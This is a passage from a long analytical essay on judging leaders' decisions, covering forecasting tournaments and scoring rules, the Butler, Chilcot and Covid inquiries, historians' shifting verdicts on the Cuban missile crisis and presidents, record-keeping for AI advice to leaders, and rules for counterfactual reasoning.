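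The evidence is thin, however. Only 15 of the 47 people who answered the nuclear questions were specialists, and only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed status. Tetlock and colleagues also calculated that the specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and that a nuclear war would have eliminated it.

Forecasting skill seems to extend to questions more than a few months ahead. Norway's defence research institute ran a tournament with 240 questions that looked 521 days ahead on average, about four times as far as the US tournament's. According to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making*, a preliminary analysis found that the best 2% of forecasters led the others by about as much as in the US tournament.

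Over much longer periods, short-range scores have been little help in deciding whom to believe. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists estimated the risk of global catastrophes in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes were known by 2025. Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of risks by 2100. Short-range skill may still help with long-range questions, since nobody yet knows which estimates for 2100 are right. But a government can't settle disagreements about those risks by siding with the people who have the best short-range scores.

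Individual forecasters in this tournament also failed to beat a rule of predicting no change. That rule does well when disasters don't happen, but it is useless to a leader who wants to know when one will. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls extending track records to long-range questions an open problem.

### Yes-or-no questions and extreme losses

Suppose shares have a 90% chance of rising 1% next week and a 10% chance of falling 20%. A forecaster who predicts a rise will usually be right, but an investor who buys the shares will lose 1.1% on average. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, gives a similar example of a trader who expects the market to rise but bets on a fall. Taleb (2019) argues in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* that skill at yes-or-no forecasts is therefore a poor guide to performance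 when the size of the result matters.

The problem is worst for quantities with fat tails, meaning that extreme cases account for much of the total. For many of these, the average size of events above a high threshold is:

average size = threshold × α / (α − 1)

α measures how quickly larger events become rarer. If α is 3, wars that kill more than 100,000 people kill 150,000 on average. If α is 1.15, they kill about 770,000. Two forecasters using these two values could agree on the chance of such a war and still differ fivefold on the expected deaths.

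If α is 1 or less, the formula gives no finite average. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, say this is true of pandemics and wars. In practice the world's population limits the deaths, but the average then depends almost entirely on the worst possible cases, and a yes-or-no record gives little information about those.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that forecasting tournaments were never meant to measure such risks. They accept that methods for improving ordinary forecasts may stop working as events become rarer, and that nobody had tested this. But they argue that people who want precautions against extreme risks also rely on probabilities, even if they don't state them. Otherwise, they say, anyone with a frightening enough story could block any technology, from genetically modified crops to particle colliders. They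 ask what a prudent US president would have done in autumn 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%.

Taleb and colleagues challenge Tetlock to prove that better probabilities help decision-makers. They doubt, for example, that raising the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make a practical difference. It usually wouldn't, because the change matters only if the leader's threshold for acting lies between those figures. But if the threshold is 16%, the true chance is 17%, and acting would prevent the conflict, the better estimate saves an expected 1% of the conflict's cost, or $10 billion for a $1 trillion conflict.

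Choosing which disasters to prepare for requires some estimate of their chances, as Tetlock argues, but Taleb is right that a good Brier score is weak evidence of skill at estimating extreme losses. The Brier score barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.980 and one who gave it 0.1% scores 0.998, although the second thought it ten times less likely. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers suggest a logarithmic score for such events, which separates these forecasters much more clearly (4.6 against 6.9). They also suggest asking forecasters for the chances of outcomes of every size, such as 1,000, 100,000 or 10 million deaths.

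### Connecting scored questions to the ones leaders ask

Leaders often ask questions whose answers nobody can score soon, such as whether a rival will become more dangerous over the next decade. Peter Scoblic and Tetlock proposed breaking these into clusters of smaller questions. As the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* explains, planners describe several possible futures and then write questions about early signs of each. Forecasters can answer those questions, and evaluators can score the answers.

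Someone still has to choose which early signs to ask about. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build networks of questions in which the answers to earlier questions change the estimated chance of a later event. The study involved 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalists. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast the four most informative early signs and its final question, whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100.

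A value-of-information score measures how much a question's answer would help. Suppose a government puts the chance of war with a neighbour at 10% and considers two early signs:

| Early sign | Chance of the sign | Chance of war if it appears | Chance of war if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbour calls up reservists | 20% | 30% | 5% |
| The neighbour seizes a border post | 1% | 90% | 9.2% |

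Without either answer, the expected Brier score for the war forecast is 0.090. Learning whether the neighbour calls up reservists would improve it to 0.080, while learning whether the border post is seized would improve it only to about 0.084. The question about reservists is more informative because a seizure is so unlikely.

The more informative question may still be useless for the decision. If the government would mobilise only when the chance of war exceeded 40%, neither answer about the reservists would change its decision, but news of a seized border post would. If the threshold were 20%, the reservists would be the more valuable sign. Evaluators therefore need to know the government's options and threshold before they can choose the right questions. They also can't check the 30% and 90% figures quickly, so they have to rely on judgment about how the early sign relates to the war.

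### The 2026 dispute over usefulness

In 2026, several people who work on forecasting publicly debated whether it had improved any decisions. One was a former British Treasury adviser who had led a team responding to the economic effects of the war in Ukraine. In this adviser's experience, senior officials often don't know which risks to examine, so they need help finding the right question more than they need a precise answer. Officials may also remove percentages from a minister's briefing because they look too technical.

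The adviser thinks decision-makers care little about a forecaster being 2% more accurate. In the adviser's view, numbers help mainly by exposing disagreement, such as when two people in a meeting discover that their estimates are 40 points apart. If so, a forecasting exercise could improve a decision without improving anyone's Brier score. The adviser now runs a forecasting organisation and wants funders to spend more on training officials, and so stands to gain if they accept this argument.

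A former top-ranked user of a play-money prediction market went further and argued that philanthropists should stop funding forecasting. The critic estimated that donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with its money, had spent nearly $100 million on it. Other grants had freed hens from cages and saved lives from malaria, but the critic could not point to any decisions that forecasting had clearly improved. The critic added that forecasting is enjoyable and that people easily mistake it for useful work.

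The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that the institute had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US national security officials, but that most of the details were confidential. In one public example, its forecasters expected AI systems to master most existing tests within a few years, and this forecast helped persuade a large funder to offer grants for better tests. He thought it fairer to compare forecasting with think tanks, whose effects are also hard to measure, and conceded that forecasting's impact had fallen far short of his hopes.

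Others objected that forecasts can influence decisions without improving them. One thought the institute might have made AI companies' policies worse, because superforecasters had put the risk of human extinction from AI at only about 1%. That objection depends on the true risk being higher, which nobody can check yet. But the defence is still incomplete, because a list of decisions that forecasts influenced doesn't show whether those decisions were better.

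### Evidence that would settle it

One defender, who works on a platform for predicting the results of social science studies, knew of no randomised trials of forecasting's impact but was working on one. A useful trial could start with decisions that don't affect the event being forecast, such as whether to issue flood warnings or stockpile a vaccine, because researchers can estimate the cost of both options afterwards.

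Officials would write down the risk at which they would act before seeing any forecasts. Researchers would then randomly give some officials forecasts from a source with a good Brier score and others forecasts from a weaker source, and compare the costs of their decisions. If better forecasts made no difference, the records could help show whether officials ignored the forecasts or whether both sources' forecasts fell on the same side of the threshold for acting. The trial should also measure staff time, because *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making* points out that researchers know much more about how forecasting methods improve accuracy than about what they cost.

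Researchers could test whether officials who score well on forecasting are also better at framing problems and inventing options. If they are, forecasting scores would be a useful guide to which officials to trust with broader decisions. But the link might not hold for AI systems, which could forecast as well as the best people and still be much worse at noticing that a minister has asked the wrong question. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), which combines AI forecasts with forecasts from other sources, cautions that its improvements are in accuracy, not in the quality of the decisions that follow.

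## Official inquiries and historians' verdicts

Official inquiries can examine parts of a decision that forecasting scores miss, including the questions ministers never asked. After a war or a disaster, a government may open its secret papers to a small group of investigators and let them question the people who took part. Historians do similar work later, often with better records. Both judge single decisions in great detail and nearly always know the outcome.

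### How an inquiry works

An inquiry's verdict depends heavily on its terms of reference, which set out what it may investigate. Governments usually write these, even when their own conduct is at issue. In February 2004, Tony Blair's government asked five senior figures, led by the former Cabinet Secretary Lord Butler, to review British intelligence on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but did not ask them whether Britain had been right to invade Iraq. The Liberal Democrats refused to take part because they thought the remit too narrow, according to the Acronym Institute's *'Collective' Misjudgements, the Butler Report finds 'Serious Flaws' in the UK's Iraq* (2004). As prime minister, Boris Johnson set the terms for the inquiry into the pandemic his government had managed, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*.

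Investigators also depend on the government for papers. The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), usually called the Butler report, describes how its members worked. They began with the assessments of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which gives ministers the agreed view of Britain's intelligence agencies. They then obtained a list of the underlying intelligence, including reports the agencies had rejected, and checked whether the JIC had evaluated it properly. They used policy papers to see how ministers had used the intelligence, and compared it with the outcome where they knew it. The most senior official in each department certified that the committee had all the relevant papers, though its members complained that some arrived slowly and that the first batches were incomplete.

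The Covid inquiry can legally compel people to give evidence, while Butler's committee relied on cooperation. No British inquiry can find anyone guilty of a crime. Researchers who count Janis and Mann's seven symptoms look for the same faults in every case, but each inquiry decides for itself what a good decision would have looked like, which makes verdicts on different wars hard to compare.

Inquiries can also take longer than the events they study. The main US inquiry into the war in Afghanistan, which Congress ordered in 2021, is still unfinished. In its third interim report, the Afghanistan War Commission (2026) said it had conducted 381 interviews with 307 people and was drafting its final report. That report is now due in August 2027 (Chaudhary and Jackson, 2026, *A Statement From The Co-Chairs Of The Afghanistan War Commission*), almost 26 years after the war began.

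The commission started drafting in earnest in 2025, but about a third of its documents arrived in 2026. It is using the new documents to refine its findings, though people who have already settled on their main themes may interpret late evidence to fit those themes. It also failed to get a small number of CIA documents and had to accept spoken briefings instead, in which the agency under examination chooses what the investigators hear. The commission plans to submit its draft in sections to the executive branch, which will decide which secrets the public version may contain.

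### Two inquiries into one war

Britain held two major inquiries that bear on its decision to invade Iraq in March 2003. Butler's committee reported in 2004. Sir John Chilcot, a member of that committee, later chaired the much broader Iraq Inquiry, which reported in 2016.

| | Butler | Chilcot |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | Under six months, in 2004 | Seven years, from 2009 to 2016 |
| Main question | Was the intelligence on weapons accurate, and did the government use it properly? | Was it right and necessary to invade, and could Britain have prepared better for the aftermath? |
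| Witnesses | 47, in private | More than 150, mostly in public |
| Evidence on Iraq's weapons | Interim findings from the team searching Iraq | The team's final report |
| Verdict on the invasion | None | It was not a last resort |

Their findings on intelligence mostly agree. Butler told reporters that the government's published dossier on Iraq's weapons had left out the JIC's warnings about how little it knew. His committee found no deliberate distortion or culpable negligence, and he called the decision to publish the dossier under the JIC's authority a collective mistake. Chilcot's team also concluded that the government had presented its judgments with unjustified certainty, and that neither the JIC nor policy officials had ever examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had any weapons or programmes of this kind.

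The reports differ most in how they assign responsibility. Butler's committee worried that Blair's informal way of working reduced the scope for "informed collective political judgement". The Iraq Inquiry went much further and listed eleven points at which a group of ministers should have discussed the policy using agreed advice from officials. One was the position Blair should take at his meeting with President George W. Bush at Camp David in September 2002. Blair had already written to Bush in July, "I will be with you, whatever". Only officials in Blair's office saw the letter before he sent it. The foreign secretary received a copy afterwards, but the defence secretary did not.

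The wider remit explains most of this difference. A committee that studies intelligence will mainly find faults in intelligence. Butler observed that the government's move towards stronger action in early 2002 did not follow from any new intelligence about Iraq. This suggests that the important choices lay outside intelligence, but his committee had no mandate to judge them.

Chilcot's team also had much more time. Chilcot told MPs that he had underestimated how long it would take to analyse more than 150,000 government documents, according to the UK Parliament's *Oral evidence*. The extra years produced a far fuller account of who knew what and when, but they also delayed the verdict until 13 years after the invasion and nine years after Blair left office.

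The agreement between the two inquiries is less reassuring because they shared a member and used many of the same papers, and the later one quotes the earlier one. Their agreement on the dossier is still convincing, because readers can compare the JIC's assessments with the published text and see that the warnings are missing.

Some of Chilcot's conclusions are harder to check. Blair feared that refusing to support the invasion would seriously damage Britain's alliance with the United States. The Iraq Inquiry thought the damage would not have lasted, because the two countries had kept cooperating despite disagreements over Suez and Vietnam, and France and Germany had opposed the invasion without lasting harm. These comparisons are useful, but Britain had already promised its support, and breaking a promise may do more damage than never making one. The inquiry acknowledged that this was a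 matter of judgment.

Scholars also disagree about how much influence Blair had. The Iraq Inquiry credited him with helping to persuade Bush to go to the United Nations in 2002 but found he had failed to change other critical decisions. A contributor to ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, thought he might have achieved more than the inquiry suggested, since the United States could easily have ignored him and some of Bush's officials badly wanted to.

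### What ministers could have known

Chilcot (2016), in *Statement by Sir John Chilcot*, rejected Blair's claim to the inquiry that nobody could have known in advance how badly the occupation would go. He said hindsight was unnecessary because, before the invasion, officials had explicitly identified the risks of internal strife, Iranian interference, regional instability and al-Qaeda activity in Iraq.

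The accurate warnings ministers received about Iraq rebut the claim that the problems were unforeseeable, but they don't show how likely those problems looked at the time. Governments receive many warnings, and investigators who know what happened will naturally notice the ones that came true. A fair test would count all the warnings ministers received, including the false ones, and assess how much weight each deserved.

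The inquiry's criticism of the planning is stronger because it would hold even if the occupation had gone smoothly. According to Civil Service World's *Chilcot Iraq report*, ministers and senior officials apparently never asked for a systematic evaluation of the risks of invading or of Britain's ability to handle them.

Dissent from the time is also useful evidence. Robin Cook, a former foreign secretary, resigned from the Cabinet just before the invasion and said that Iraq probably had no weapons that could strike a strategic target such as a city. The Iraq Inquiry cites him to show that a minister could draw a different conclusion from the same information. But Cook also thought Iraq probably had biological toxins and chemical munitions for use on the battlefield, so he was partly wrong too. Dissent is also limited as evidence because in almost any controversy, someone who objected will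 turn out to have been right.

In some cases the records show that a leader understood a risk and accepted it. The Joint Intelligence Committee told ministers that invading Iraq would increase the threat from al-Qaeda. Blair said he knew this but thought it would be wrong to back down because of terrorism. Critics can therefore fault his judgment, but they can't say he was unaware of the risk. In the Tony Blair Institute's *Statement in Response to The Report of the Chilcot Iraq Inquiry* (2016), he took full responsibility for the decision.

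### The cost of a week's delay

In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its findings on how Britain's leaders handled the pandemic. Its chair, the retired judge Baroness Hallett, concluded that the response of the country's four governments was often "too little, too late" (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). She found that the lockdowns saved lives but became inevitable only because of what the governments had done and failed to do.

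Britain went into lockdown on 23 March 2020. The most widely reported finding was that locking down a week earlier would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave, according to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*. Hallett put the reduction in deaths up to 1 July at 48%.

These figures closely match those in a 2021 study by Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial College London. They fitted a model of the epidemic to data on deaths, hospital patients and infections, then simulated a lockdown one week earlier, which reduced estimated deaths from 48,600 to 25,600. If infections double in a week, a lockdown that starts a week earlier begins when there are about half as many infections, so about half as many people die.

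The estimate is very uncertain. Knock and colleagues' 95% range for deaths with an earlier lockdown was 15,900 to 38,400, so locking down earlier could have saved anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000 lives. News reports did not always make this clear. KION, an American broadcaster, reported that at least 23,000 people would have survived.

A more basic criticism is that the model may overestimate the lockdown's effect. Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, worked backwards from dates of death to estimate when people caught the virus. He concluded that fatal infections were probably falling before the lockdown began, because people had changed their behaviour after milder government advice on 16 March. If he is right, locking down a week earlier would probably have saved fewer than 23,000 lives.

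According to the BBC, the inquiry also thought Britain might have avoided a lockdown altogether by introducing voluntary measures before 16 March. Wood's result fits this conclusion better than Knock and colleagues' model does. In that model, only the lockdown consistently made the epidemic shrink, and milder measures would just have slowed it. Both of the inquiry's claims could be true if slowing the epidemic had allowed time for something else, such as mass testing, but they assume different things about how well voluntary measures work.

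The 23,000 figure measures only part of the delay's effect. It leaves out the harm an extra week of lockdown would have done, and the later waves in which some people protected by an earlier lockdown might have caught the virus anyway. It is also a poor measure of how well ministers judged the evidence, because the modellers used data that didn't exist in mid-March. A better guide is what advisers had told ministers by then. On 16 March, another Imperial team published a projection of about 250,000 deaths in Great Britain if the government tried only to slow the epidemic. Ministers had this serious warning a week before the lockdown, although other advisers were less certain.

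Hallett, in *Module 2 Report*, says combining the investigations into the four governments allowed the inquiry to compare their choices in the same emergency. This is an advantage over a study of one government. But the comparison can't show what an earlier first lockdown would have done, because all four governments locked down together, and those in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland relied heavily on the UK government. It is more informative for autumn 2020, when Wales began a short lockdown almost two weeks before England did.

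### Successes that nobody investigates

Governments mostly order inquiries after failures, so investigators seldom learn whether the faults they find are just as common before successes. Suppose leaders make 100 major decisions, of which 20 fail, and that they relied on informal meetings before 16 of the failures. An inquiry into the failures would find informality in 80% of them and might well blame it. But whether informality matters depends on the 80 successes:

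| Informal meetings before the 80 successes | Failure rate after informal meetings | Failure rate after formal meetings |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 20% | 20% |
| 32 | 33% | 8% |

In the first row, informality makes no difference to the failure rate. In the second, informal decisions fail about four times as often as formal ones. An inquiry that looks only at failures would see the same 16 cases out of 20 in both rows.

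The evidence on Iraq has this weakness. Blair's chief of staff, Jonathan Powell, wrote that most of the Blair government's important decisions came from informal meetings or Cabinet committees, so informality was common in decisions that never led to an inquiry. Formal meetings don't guarantee success. The Iraq Inquiry heard that ministers met 46 times between September 2001 and January 2002 to manage the response to terrorism and the military action in Afghanistan, where the Taliban returned to power in 2021. One such case doesn't show that meetings are useless, but the inquiry could not tell how much difference more of them would have made over Iraq.

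Butler's committee partly avoided judging intelligence by its failures alone. Its remit extended beyond Iraq, so it also studied intelligence on Libya and on the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology. Butler said that these cases had gone better, and that the public hears about intelligence failures but almost never about successes.

Lucky successes are especially likely to escape examination. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, Britain sent a fleet and recaptured them. The official inquiry under Lord Franks studied the events leading up to the invasion. Its remit did not cover whether Britain had been right to go to war to recover the islands, as Butler pointed out when critics called his own remit narrow. Several Argentine bombs hit British ships without exploding. If more of them had exploded, Britain might have lost the war, and an inquiry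 would probably have closely examined the decision to send the fleet.

People also tend to treat a near miss as a success. In experiments that Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published in 2008, participants rated the manager of a space mission that survived only by luck almost as highly as one whose mission had gone well, and much more highly than one whose mission had failed. Aviation makes better use of near misses. Since 1976, American pilots and controllers have been able to report them confidentially to a system run by NASA, so investigators can study dangerous practices before they cause a fatal accident.

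A government could do something similar by choosing decisions for review before it knows how they will turn out. For instance, it could randomly pick one in five of its major security decisions each year and preserve all the papers. Reviewers would then see ordinary and successful decisions as well as disasters, and could measure how often informal meetings preceded each kind.

### How the missile crisis changed

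Historians have more freedom than inquiries and can revise a verdict as evidence appears. Their view of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis has changed repeatedly. The Soviet Union had secretly placed nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade and demanded their removal. After 13 days the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw them.

The first influential histories of the Cuban missile crisis came from Kennedy's circle. In 1965, Arthur Schlesinger, a historian who had worked in the White House, described Kennedy's handling of the crisis as "so matchlessly calibrated". A posthumous memoir by Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, appeared in 1969 and reinforced the picture of a president who combined firmness with restraint. Readers could easily conclude that Khrushchev had simply backed down.

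Kennedy helped end the Cuban missile crisis by secretly promising to remove American missiles from Turkey, and his advisers hid the promise from the public. At a conference in Moscow in 1989, his former speechwriter Theodore Sorensen admitted that he had edited Robert Kennedy's memoir to conceal the deal. By then, people had been drawing lessons about standing firm from the crisis for more than 25 years, although it had ended partly through compromise.

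Kennedy had also secretly recorded many of the meetings. Ernest May and Philip Zelikow published transcripts in 1997, and the historian Sheldon Stern later compared the tapes with the memoirs. Stern found that Robert Kennedy had often argued for tougher action than his book suggested. The president comes out rather well, because he repeatedly resisted advisers who wanted to bomb or invade Cuba and argued for accepting the trade over Turkey when most of his advisers opposed it.

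Later Soviet evidence made the Cuban missile crisis look far more dangerous. At a conference in Havana in 1992, a Soviet general revealed that Soviet troops in Cuba had had short-range nuclear weapons that could have struck an American invasion force. In 2002, participants described how an American crew had dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the submarine's exhausted captain considered firing the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped dissuade him. Historians still dispute how close the submarine came to firing, because the story depends on memories recounted decades later.

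The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017) that avoiding nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis required luck. In his view, scholars and officials have mistaken survival for proof that leaders can control such crises. A leader who believes they can be controlled may take greater risks in the next one.

Kennedy may have decided well even if Pelopidas is right. By choosing a blockade instead of an air strike, he gave both sides time to negotiate and avoided an invasion that could have faced nuclear weapons. A good decision in a dangerous crisis may be one that needs less luck than the alternatives. But the peaceful ending is weak evidence of good management. If well-managed crises end peacefully 90% of the time and badly managed ones 60% of the time, a peaceful ending multiplies the odds of good management by only 1.5.

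The discovery of the short-range weapons also shouldn't raise Kennedy's grade by much. They made an invasion far more dangerous than he knew, so avoiding one was a better choice than he could have realised. Kennedy deserves credit for allowing for unknown dangers, and the tapes are good evidence that he did. Without the tapes, historians would have had to guess his reasoning from his admirers' memoirs.

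### Ranking presidents

Polls of historians show how far the reputations of whole presidencies can move. The American television network C-SPAN has asked historians to score presidents on ten qualities, including crisis leadership, and combined the scores into a ranking:

| President | 2000 | 2009 | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham Lincoln | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dwight Eisenhower | 9 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
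| Woodrow Wilson | 6 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Andrew Jackson | 13 | 13 | 18 | 22 |
| Ulysses Grant | 33 | 23 | 22 | 20 |
| George W. Bush | – | 36 | 33 | 29 |

The top and bottom of the list hardly change, but presidents in between can rise or fall many places. Eisenhower ranked only 22nd out of 31 in a 1962 poll by Schlesinger's father, also a historian. Many people then saw him as passive and thought he left the work to others. After his private papers became available, scholars such as Fred Greenstein found that he had often directed policy from behind the scenes.

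Historians' grades can change without new evidence when their standards change. Jackson and Wilson fell largely because historians came to give more weight to Jackson's expulsion of Native Americans and Wilson's support for racial segregation, both of which they had long known about.

Different polls rank presidents very similarly, but this is weak evidence that individual historians agree. Suppose only 30% of the variation in individual historians' scores comes from the profession's shared view of the presidents, and the rest from personal disagreement. The average score from 142 historians, the number C-SPAN surveyed in 2021, would still have a reliability of 98%, by the same formula that applies to hospital reviewers. Two large polls could then match almost perfectly even if any two historians often disagreed.

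Political loyalties also affect rankings, especially those of recent presidents. In a 2024 survey of presidential experts, Democrats ranked Joe Biden 13th and Republicans ranked him 30th. Even where experts agree, they may be rewarding something other than good decisions. The psychologist Dean Simonton found that a few facts predict rankings quite well, including how long presidents served, how many years they led the country in war and whether they were assassinated.

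### Records of AI advice

Inquiries could judge Blair's promise to Bush because the letter survived. The Covid inquiry had a harder time with WhatsApp messages, which ministers and officials had used heavily. About 5,000 messages from Johnson's phone were missing, covering the period from late January to early June 2020, which included the decision to lock down. A leader's conversations with a chatbot could disappear just as easily, and an inquiry would need more than the text of the conversation:

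| Record | What investigators could check |
|---|---|
| Every prompt and attached file | Whether the leader asked a loaded question or left out important facts |
| Every answer, with the time | Whether the advice arrived before the decision |
| The model's version, settings and hidden instructions | Whether it would give the same advice again |
| The sources it searched | Whether the advice rested on bad information |
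| Advice from officials on the same question | Whether the AI system added anything |
| The leader's view before asking | Whether the leader's mind changed |

Existing laws cover some of this. In the United States, the Presidential Records Act of 1978 requires presidents to document their deliberations and decisions, and the Federal Records Act covers information that agencies record in any form. Official conversations with a chatbot fit both descriptions. But presidents largely control their own records while in office, and neither law mentions model versions or settings. Under British guidance from 2023, ministers and officials should copy significant government business from private messaging services into official systems. They decide what is significant, and may not realise for years that a particular conversation mattered.

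The European Union's AI Act comes closer to what an inquiry would need, because it requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to keep automatic logs. But the minimum period is generally six months. The Iraq Inquiry began six years after the invasion, so a log from the week of the decision could have been deleted more than five years earlier. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

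The AI model that advised the leader may also be unavailable, because companies regularly withdraw old models. A newer version may answer the same question differently. If a government kept access to the exact version, investigators could rerun the leader's prompt to check whether the advice was typical and whether it depended on what the leader seemed to want.

Of these records, the leader's view before consulting the AI system is the easiest to create and probably the least likely to exist. A leader could spend two minutes writing down the preferred option, the estimated chance of success and what would change the decision. If the leader then chose the same option for the same reasons, the system probably had little influence. If the choice changed, the system may have caused it, though a colleague or more time to think could have done the same. Methods for testing what the leader would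 have chosen without the system need this kind of baseline.

Leaders have reasons to resist keeping records that investigators may read. When the British government blocked the release of Cabinet minutes about Iraq in 2009, the justice secretary, Jack Straw, argued that ministers must feel free to raise unpopular options without fear of having to answer for them later. A leader who expects investigators to read every prompt may ask safer questions or switch to a private phone. Sealing the records for a fixed period, but letting an official inquiry open them early, would reduce that fear.

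## Methods for estimating what would have happened otherwise

Inquiries often base their verdicts on claims about what would have happened under a different decision. Chilcot's team thought Britain's alliance with the United States would have survived a refusal to invade Iraq, and the Covid inquiry relied on a model of what an earlier lockdown would have done. Researchers can support such claims by reasoning carefully about a single case or by using other countries, leaders or votes to estimate the alternative outcome.

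### Rules for what-if arguments

Anyone who says a decision caused a disaster implies that a different decision would probably have avoided it, so a leader's critics need counterfactuals. The historian E. H. Carr dismissed counterfactuals as parlour games, because writers can pick any turning point, invent what follows and confirm what they already believed. In 1996 Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed rules for telling good counterfactuals from bad ones. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, reorganised these rules and included some suggested by later scholars.

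Suppose a critic claims that the United States would not have invaded Iraq in 2003 if Al Gore had beaten George W. Bush in the 2000 election. The main tests apply like this:

| Test | Question | The Gore case |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | What exactly changes, and what follows? | Gore wins in 2000, and the US doesn't invade Iraq by the end of 2004 |
| Smallest plausible change | How much history has to be different? | A few hundred votes in Florida |
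| Consistent assumptions | What else would have changed, and what would have stayed the same? | Gore appoints other advisers, but the September 11 attacks still happen |
| Fit with the facts | Does the story match what we know about the people and conditions? | Gore's past votes and speeches, the faulty intelligence, public opinion |
| Fit with theory and evidence | Does the supposed cause work this way elsewhere? | How far presidents' own beliefs affect decisions about war |
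| Return to the original course | Could something else have led to the same result? | A later crisis with Saddam Hussein |
| Rival stories | Is the opposite claim more convincing? | Gore also goes to war |

The Gore argument is very strong by the test of smallest change, since Bush officially won Florida by 537 votes. Replacing one leader also leaves the economy, the army and public attitudes as they were. By contrast, arguing that a democratic Soviet Union would have avoided the Cold War requires imagining decades of different history, any part of which might explain the result.

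Levy applies the same test to options that leaders passed over. If a leader missed an option because a message went astray, imagining that the message arrived is a small change. If the leader rejected the option as too costly or politically ruinous, imagining that the leader chose it is a large change, because those reasons would still have applied. The test suits historians who want to explain events. An evaluator grading the decision may still ask what the rejected option would have produced, but has to say how the leader came to choose it, because that can affect the result. For example, a president whom Congress forces into a peace deal may carry it out badly.

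The assumptions used to estimate what would have happened otherwise must be consistent with each other. The economist Robert Fogel estimated how the American economy would have grown without railways, and assumed that cars would have helped to replace them. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that the technology needed for cars would also have made railways possible.

Even when a counterfactual starts from a plausible change, its consequences can be uncertain. The political scientist Frank Harvey studied Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers, public pressure and the failures of US intelligence, and concluded that Gore would probably have invaded Iraq too. According to Elman, Ferguson and Mueller (2017), in *Forum on “Symposium on Counterfactual Analysis”*, Harvey thinks that most critics compare Bush going to war with Gore keeping the peace, and neglect the possibility of Gore going to war.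 If Gore would have invaded as well, choosing a different president would not have prevented the war, and reformers should pay more attention to problems such as bad intelligence.

The evidence about what Gore would have done about Iraq as president is mixed. He voted for the 1991 Gulf War as a senator, but criticised Bush's plans for Iraq in a September 2002 speech. He was then out of office and did not receive the president's briefings, so the speech is an imperfect guide to how he would have acted as president.

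Scholars also disagree about the rules. The historian Niall Ferguson would drop the test of fit with theory, because he thinks history has no well-established generalisations. Levy agrees that they are scarce and accepts weaker evidence in their place. Ferguson would also allow only alternatives that people considered at the time and recorded. Levy considers this too strict, because some records are lost and people under a repressive government may be afraid to record their thoughts. Another historian, Frank Gavin, warns that counterfactuals can bias researchers towards individuals and accidents, which are easier to imagine differently than an economic system. An evaluator who relies on counterfactuals may therefore exaggerate how much a leader's choice mattered.

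### Longer chains

A critic might argue that if Gore had won, the United States would not have invaded Iraq, Saddam Hussein would have stayed in power, Iraq would have avoided a civil war, the Islamic State group would never have captured Iraqi cities, and fewer refugees would have fled to Europe. Suppose each of these five steps has an 80% chance of being right if the earlier ones are. The chance that every step so far is right falls to 64% after two steps, 51% after three and 33% after all five (0.8^5). The chance of fewer refugees could be higher than 33%, because that could also have happened for some other reason.

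Over longer periods, events also have more time to return to their original course. In 1965 the United States escalated the Vietnam War after an attack on its base at Pleiku. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, said that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would come along soon. If he was right, preventing that attack would only have delayed the escalation.

People's actions can also lead to the original outcome even if an earlier event is changed. Richard Ned Lebow argues that the First World War would probably not have happened if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived in 1914. He thinks that by 1917 Russia would have grown so strong that Germany would have adopted a defensive strategy. Levy replies that German leaders foresaw Russia's growing strength, which gave them a strong reason to fight sooner.

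*Tetlock and Counter-factual History*, an essay defending short-range counterfactuals, argues that incidents shocking enough to start a major war are very rare, so it treats removing one as a real change. It also argues that Lenin's followers would not have seized power in Russia if he had died in early 1917, since no other party seriously considered such a coup. This reasoning can hold for 1917 but fail for Vietnam, because it depends on how often a suitable trigger comes along. Historians can partly check this by counting similar incidents.

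### Experts who invent their own control group

Experts often use counterfactuals to defend their politics. In the early 1990s Tetlock asked specialists whether the Soviet Union would still have existed if Ronald Reagan had never been president. Conservatives tended to think it would, and liberals tended to think it would not. Tetlock (2015) recalls in *Counterfactual History* that the answers correlated so strongly with ideology that he could have used the question to measure ideology.

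Both sides agreed on how easily history could have changed, and accepted that a gunman nearly killed Reagan in 1981. They disagreed about what would have followed if he had died, which nobody can observe. Tetlock compares this to an experiment in which the scientist always gets to make up the control group's results.

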